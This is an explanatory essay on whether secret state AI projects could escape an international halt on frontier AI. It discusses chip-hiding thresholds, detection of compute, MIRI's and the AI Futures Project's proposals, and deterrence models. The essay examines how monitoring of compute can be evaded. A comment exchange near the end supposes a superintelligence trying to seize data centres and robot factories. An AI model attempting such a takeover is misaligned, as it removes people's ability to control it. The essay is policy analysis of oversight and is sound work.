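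A hidden project might not need to train a model from scratch, because it could start with one that a company has published or that spies have stolen. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, MIRI's draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training of an existing model. A site with 1,000 H100e would exceed that limit in three days.

Finding the site after a training run has finished would not undo the result. A trained model is a set of files, and the project could have copied them to other machines before inspectors arrived. Inspectors could seize the chips and prevent the next run, but they would also have to search for the copies.

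### Experiments and staff

These training times assume that the project already knows what to train and how. In practice, developers try out many ideas on smaller models first, and most of those experiments do not end up in the final product.

Some of this work needs very little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, by MIRI's Aaron Scher, cites a study of the technical innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. For about half of them, the developers used fewer than 8 H100e, or a total of about 10²¹ operations. Eight H100s fit in one server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A site with 10,000 H100e could run 1,250 such experiments at once.

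But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Scher also cites research showing that the value of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. If a project tested each promising idea with 1 per cent of the computation planned for a final run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, each test would occupy all 10,000 H100e for about two weeks. The project could do 25 tests a year, but would have no chips left for the final run while it did them.

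Scher notes that studies disagree about how much a shortage of chips slows research, and that nobody has settled the question in public. A hidden site would fall behind quickly if large experiments are the main constraint, but it could keep up better than its share of the world's chips suggests if the main constraint is good ideas.

The project also needs people who know how to train frontier models, and there may be only thousands or tens of thousands of them. It could not advertise for staff, and those who joined could not publish their work. Scher expects that if an agreement made such research a crime, total worldwide effort would fall to 1 to 10 per cent of its earlier level. He calls this figure speculative, and a worldwide estimate is weak evidence about a state that orders its best engineers to work on a secret project and protects them from prosecution.

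AI systems may eventually do much of the research themselves, so fewer people would need to know about the project. But the chips running those systems would be unavailable for experiments, so automation would relieve the shortage of people more than the shortage of hardware.

### Why smaller sites matter more each year

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. A widely cited 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues is that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of five to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a reduction by a factor of 2.8 a year, and the interval corresponds to factors of 1.8 to 5.3.

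The difference between those rates becomes very large after a few years. The table below starts with the 100,000 H100e that could perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 145 days, and shows how many H100e would be needed at later dates to produce an equally good model in the same 145 days.

| Years later | Halving every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55,000 | 35,000 | 19,000 |
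| 3 | 17,000 | 4,400 | 680 |
| 5 | 5,100 | 550 | 24 |

At the slowest rate, the site would still be large enough after three years for a satellite search to have a good chance of finding it. At the middle rate it would probably be too small for that, and at the fastest it would need less power than a large supermarket.

This is the basis of Koopmanschap and Barten's main argument. As the computation needed for a dangerous model falls, an agreement has to lower its threshold to keep covering such models, and inspectors must then look for smaller, less conspicuous sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity will fail before the other two tasks of enforcement. At a monitored site, inspectors check each chip individually, so a lower threshold makes their work more expensive but still possible. If the threshold fell so far that someone could make the necessary chips in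 a small secret factory, the factory would still be easier to find than the data centres that used them.

The table probably overstates the danger in one respect. The estimate by Ho and colleagues comes from years in which researchers shared their ideas and had a growing supply of chips to test them on. An agreement that restricted research as well as hardware would slow the decline in the computation needed, though Koopmanschap and Barten leave open by how much. Some of the best methods also save the most computation in very large runs, so they may help a small site less than the average suggests.

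They expect detection to fail first, but they do not recommend putting most research money into it, because progress may be easier on the other two tasks. That advice is sensible if an agreement starts soon, but it does less about chips that have already disappeared, such as the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had taken to China.

More chips would also shorten the time available for a response. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models an agreement in which two countries pause AI development and the one that is six months behind secretly resumes. It needs 12 months to reach the leader's level if it resumes at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumes after a year, and only 5.7 if it resumes after two. The time shrinks because both countries keep installing chips during the pause, even though their AI models don't improve. Gan assumes that their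 computing capacity doubles every six months. If detection took ten months, it would come early enough for a project that began at the start of the pause, but too late for one that began a year afterwards.

Gan's figures come from an illustrative scenario in which the follower restarts its entire national programme. A small hidden site with no new chips would not speed up in this way, because it would gain only from better methods. This is another reason to stop new chips from reaching it.

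### MIRI's reply: some cheating would be survivable

Critics of MIRI's proposed halt often object that states would sign the agreement and then cheat. MIRI replies that inspectors would find most of the hardware and watch most of the researchers, and that fear of the consequences would deter the cheating that inspectors couldn't prevent.

MIRI does not claim that inspectors would find every chip, and one of its researchers has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring, though he stresses that nobody knows. He expects the number to shrink as chips wear out, if inspectors keep new ones from replacing them, but there are no good estimates of how long that would take.

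The hidden project would also struggle to test its ideas. Under MIRI's plan, developers would have to report any training run above 10²² operations on declared chips, along with the code. Inspectors could check the code against a list of approved methods, probably using software. This would keep a state from using its declared data centres to test new methods at scale for a secret site. But it could still run small experiments there, and the checks would not cover the secret site's own chips.

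MIRI's optimism is more plausible at the bottom of its range than at the top. With 10,000 H100e, a project would need four years to complete the largest training run in Epoch AI's 2025 estimates, and much longer if it used most of its chips for experiments. With 500,000 in one place, it would need 29 days. Hardware would then hardly limit the project, and the agreement would depend on finding the site or keeping skilled people out of it. Such a site would draw hundreds of megawatts, so a state would probably have to divide the chips among many buildings to hide them.

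The reply's point about deterrence assumes that leaders believe superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Leaders who believed that would pay for better inspections, accept intrusive ones at home and threaten to destroy the hardware of anyone who refused. They would also have little reason to cheat. A government would be more tempted to cheat if it had signed under pressure or thought it could control a superintelligence. The shared fear would restrain such governments least, so inspections matter most for them.

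During a long halt, outsiders would know less and less about what a secret project might have achieved. One suggestion is for the international authority to run its own supervised project with as many chips as it thinks a violator could have hidden. This would give a rough idea of the violator's progress, but it would also mean developing the technology that the agreement is meant to prevent. MIRI has not taken a firm position on the idea.

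### "Plan A": staying ahead of the hidden project

*AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", is a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. It is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both sides can audit, and let AI advance under a shared ceiling. In the mid-2030s, they pause development when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts.

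In this plan, a violator has to overtake legal projects that are still advancing. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the two governments can trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips through customer records and searches for large data centres. He assumes that China hides the other 1.5 per cent and uses it to build the most dangerous military AI it can. China would then need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. The deal therefore has to achieve its purpose within that time.

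The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently. Alexander's 1.5 per cent is just above the top of that range, so his figure of a decade seems to be for a bad case.

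The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, so even these small percentages correspond to between 200,000 and 2.8 million H100e. In online comments, a co-author described a version with about 500,000 hidden H100e. Legal AI research in that version would have about 100 million, or 200 times as many.

That ratio is the main reason the authors expect the hidden project to progress so slowly. They also assume that it can copy published methods but not hardware. The deal slows the development of better algorithms but allows the number of legal chips to grow, so the hidden project falls further behind.

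The hidden project's 500,000 H100e could repeat the largest training run in Epoch AI's 2025 estimates in a month. The estimate that it would take a decade to get from there to an intelligence explosion comes from a model of AI progress that nobody can test in advance. A much more efficient method could shorten that to a few years.

Estimates of the chance of detection are vaguer. In a comment, an author called it "very likely" that someone would discover a project of that size, and was more confident about detection in 2040, when the scenario includes better lie detectors and audits that protect trade secrets. The role of lie detectors is doubtful. Scher notes that the CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their staff, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. He suggests that even weak signals could be used, but only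 as a reason to investigate further.

In the discussion that followed the scenario's publication, one reader proposed destroying the chip factories and many existing chips instead of letting legal AI advance. An author replied that the AI Futures Project considered this a serious option, but that a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips might then be more dangerous. Under Plan A, the cluster's operators would be far behind everyone else, but in a world without other advanced AI, they could spend ten years improving their methods and end up with a commanding lead. The author added that the comparison was not obvious either way.

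The reader answered that the chips would probably fail after about five years, and that a superintelligence in a world with few computers and robots would have little to work with. It would have to build factories and weapons, which other countries would notice. Under Plan A, the same system could try to take over huge data centres and robot factories that already existed. These are comments, not research, but they identify a real trade-off, in which letting legal AI advance makes a hidden project relatively weaker but gives it more to seize if it does get ahead.

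Another reader thought that efficient algorithms would defeat the plan, because researchers might publish a method for building superhuman AI on modest hardware. Others replied that most algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute and that the plan includes measures to slow it. Alexander accepts a version of the objection, writing that agreements that don't rely on trust become impossible once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI. That is close to Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusion, but he expects the world to have a few decades before computers reach that point.

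### Can states deter a project they cannot find?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence that does not need a treaty and is named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, go as far as bombing data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected the others to act.

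The threat is much more credible against large, well-known data centres than against a site nobody has found. A government that took it seriously would have a strong reason to move its most sensitive work to smaller, hidden sites and accept slower progress. The proposal could therefore encourage concealment that would undermine it.

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, objects that states cannot reliably tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. They can count chips and measure power, but a better algorithm can speed up a project without adding a building. A government could therefore miss a breakthrough and act too late, or mistake ordinary work for one and attack without cause. Between two nuclear powers, an attack without cause might be worse than acting too late.

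One reply is that deterrence can work without reliable detection, because a government only has to believe that cheating is a bad bet. Gan's model of an agreement shows how. In its example, each country values a successful agreement at 2.5, a secret advance that nobody answers in time at 3.2, and an open race at 1.0. If the other side discovers the secret advance in time, it restarts its own programme and both are back in the race. With a probability *p* of timely discovery, cheating does not pay as long as

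*p* × 1.0 + (1 − *p*) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

This requires *p* to be at least 32 per cent. At that minimum, a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68 per cent chance of success, which is too high a risk if a single success could be catastrophic.

Gan chose these values for illustration, and the result depends heavily on them. If a government thought a successful breakout was worth 5 instead of 3.2, the chance of discovery would have to be at least 63 per cent. Superintelligence might give its owner lasting military dominance, so the higher figure may be closer to the value a government would assign.

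Monitors also have to detect violations faster as a pause goes on. To have a 32 per cent chance of discovering a violation within 12 months, they must be fast enough to find one in 31 months on average. After two years of pause they have only 5.7 months to respond, so the average has to fall to 15 months to give the same chance. In Gan's example, monitoring that fast becomes too expensive for the two countries after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, they could afford it for almost 32 months, still well short of Plan A's five-year pause.

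Arnold's objection applies most strongly to threats of sabotage, which require knowing where the project is. Rivals could threaten sanctions, or retaliation against something else the violator values, with only convincing evidence that the project exists and of who is running it. An informant who knew about a secret site but not its location could provide that evidence. So could records of tens of thousands of missing chips, together with the disappearance of a group of engineers. But the violator could deny everything, and its rivals would have to decide how severely to punish it without being able to show anyone the site.
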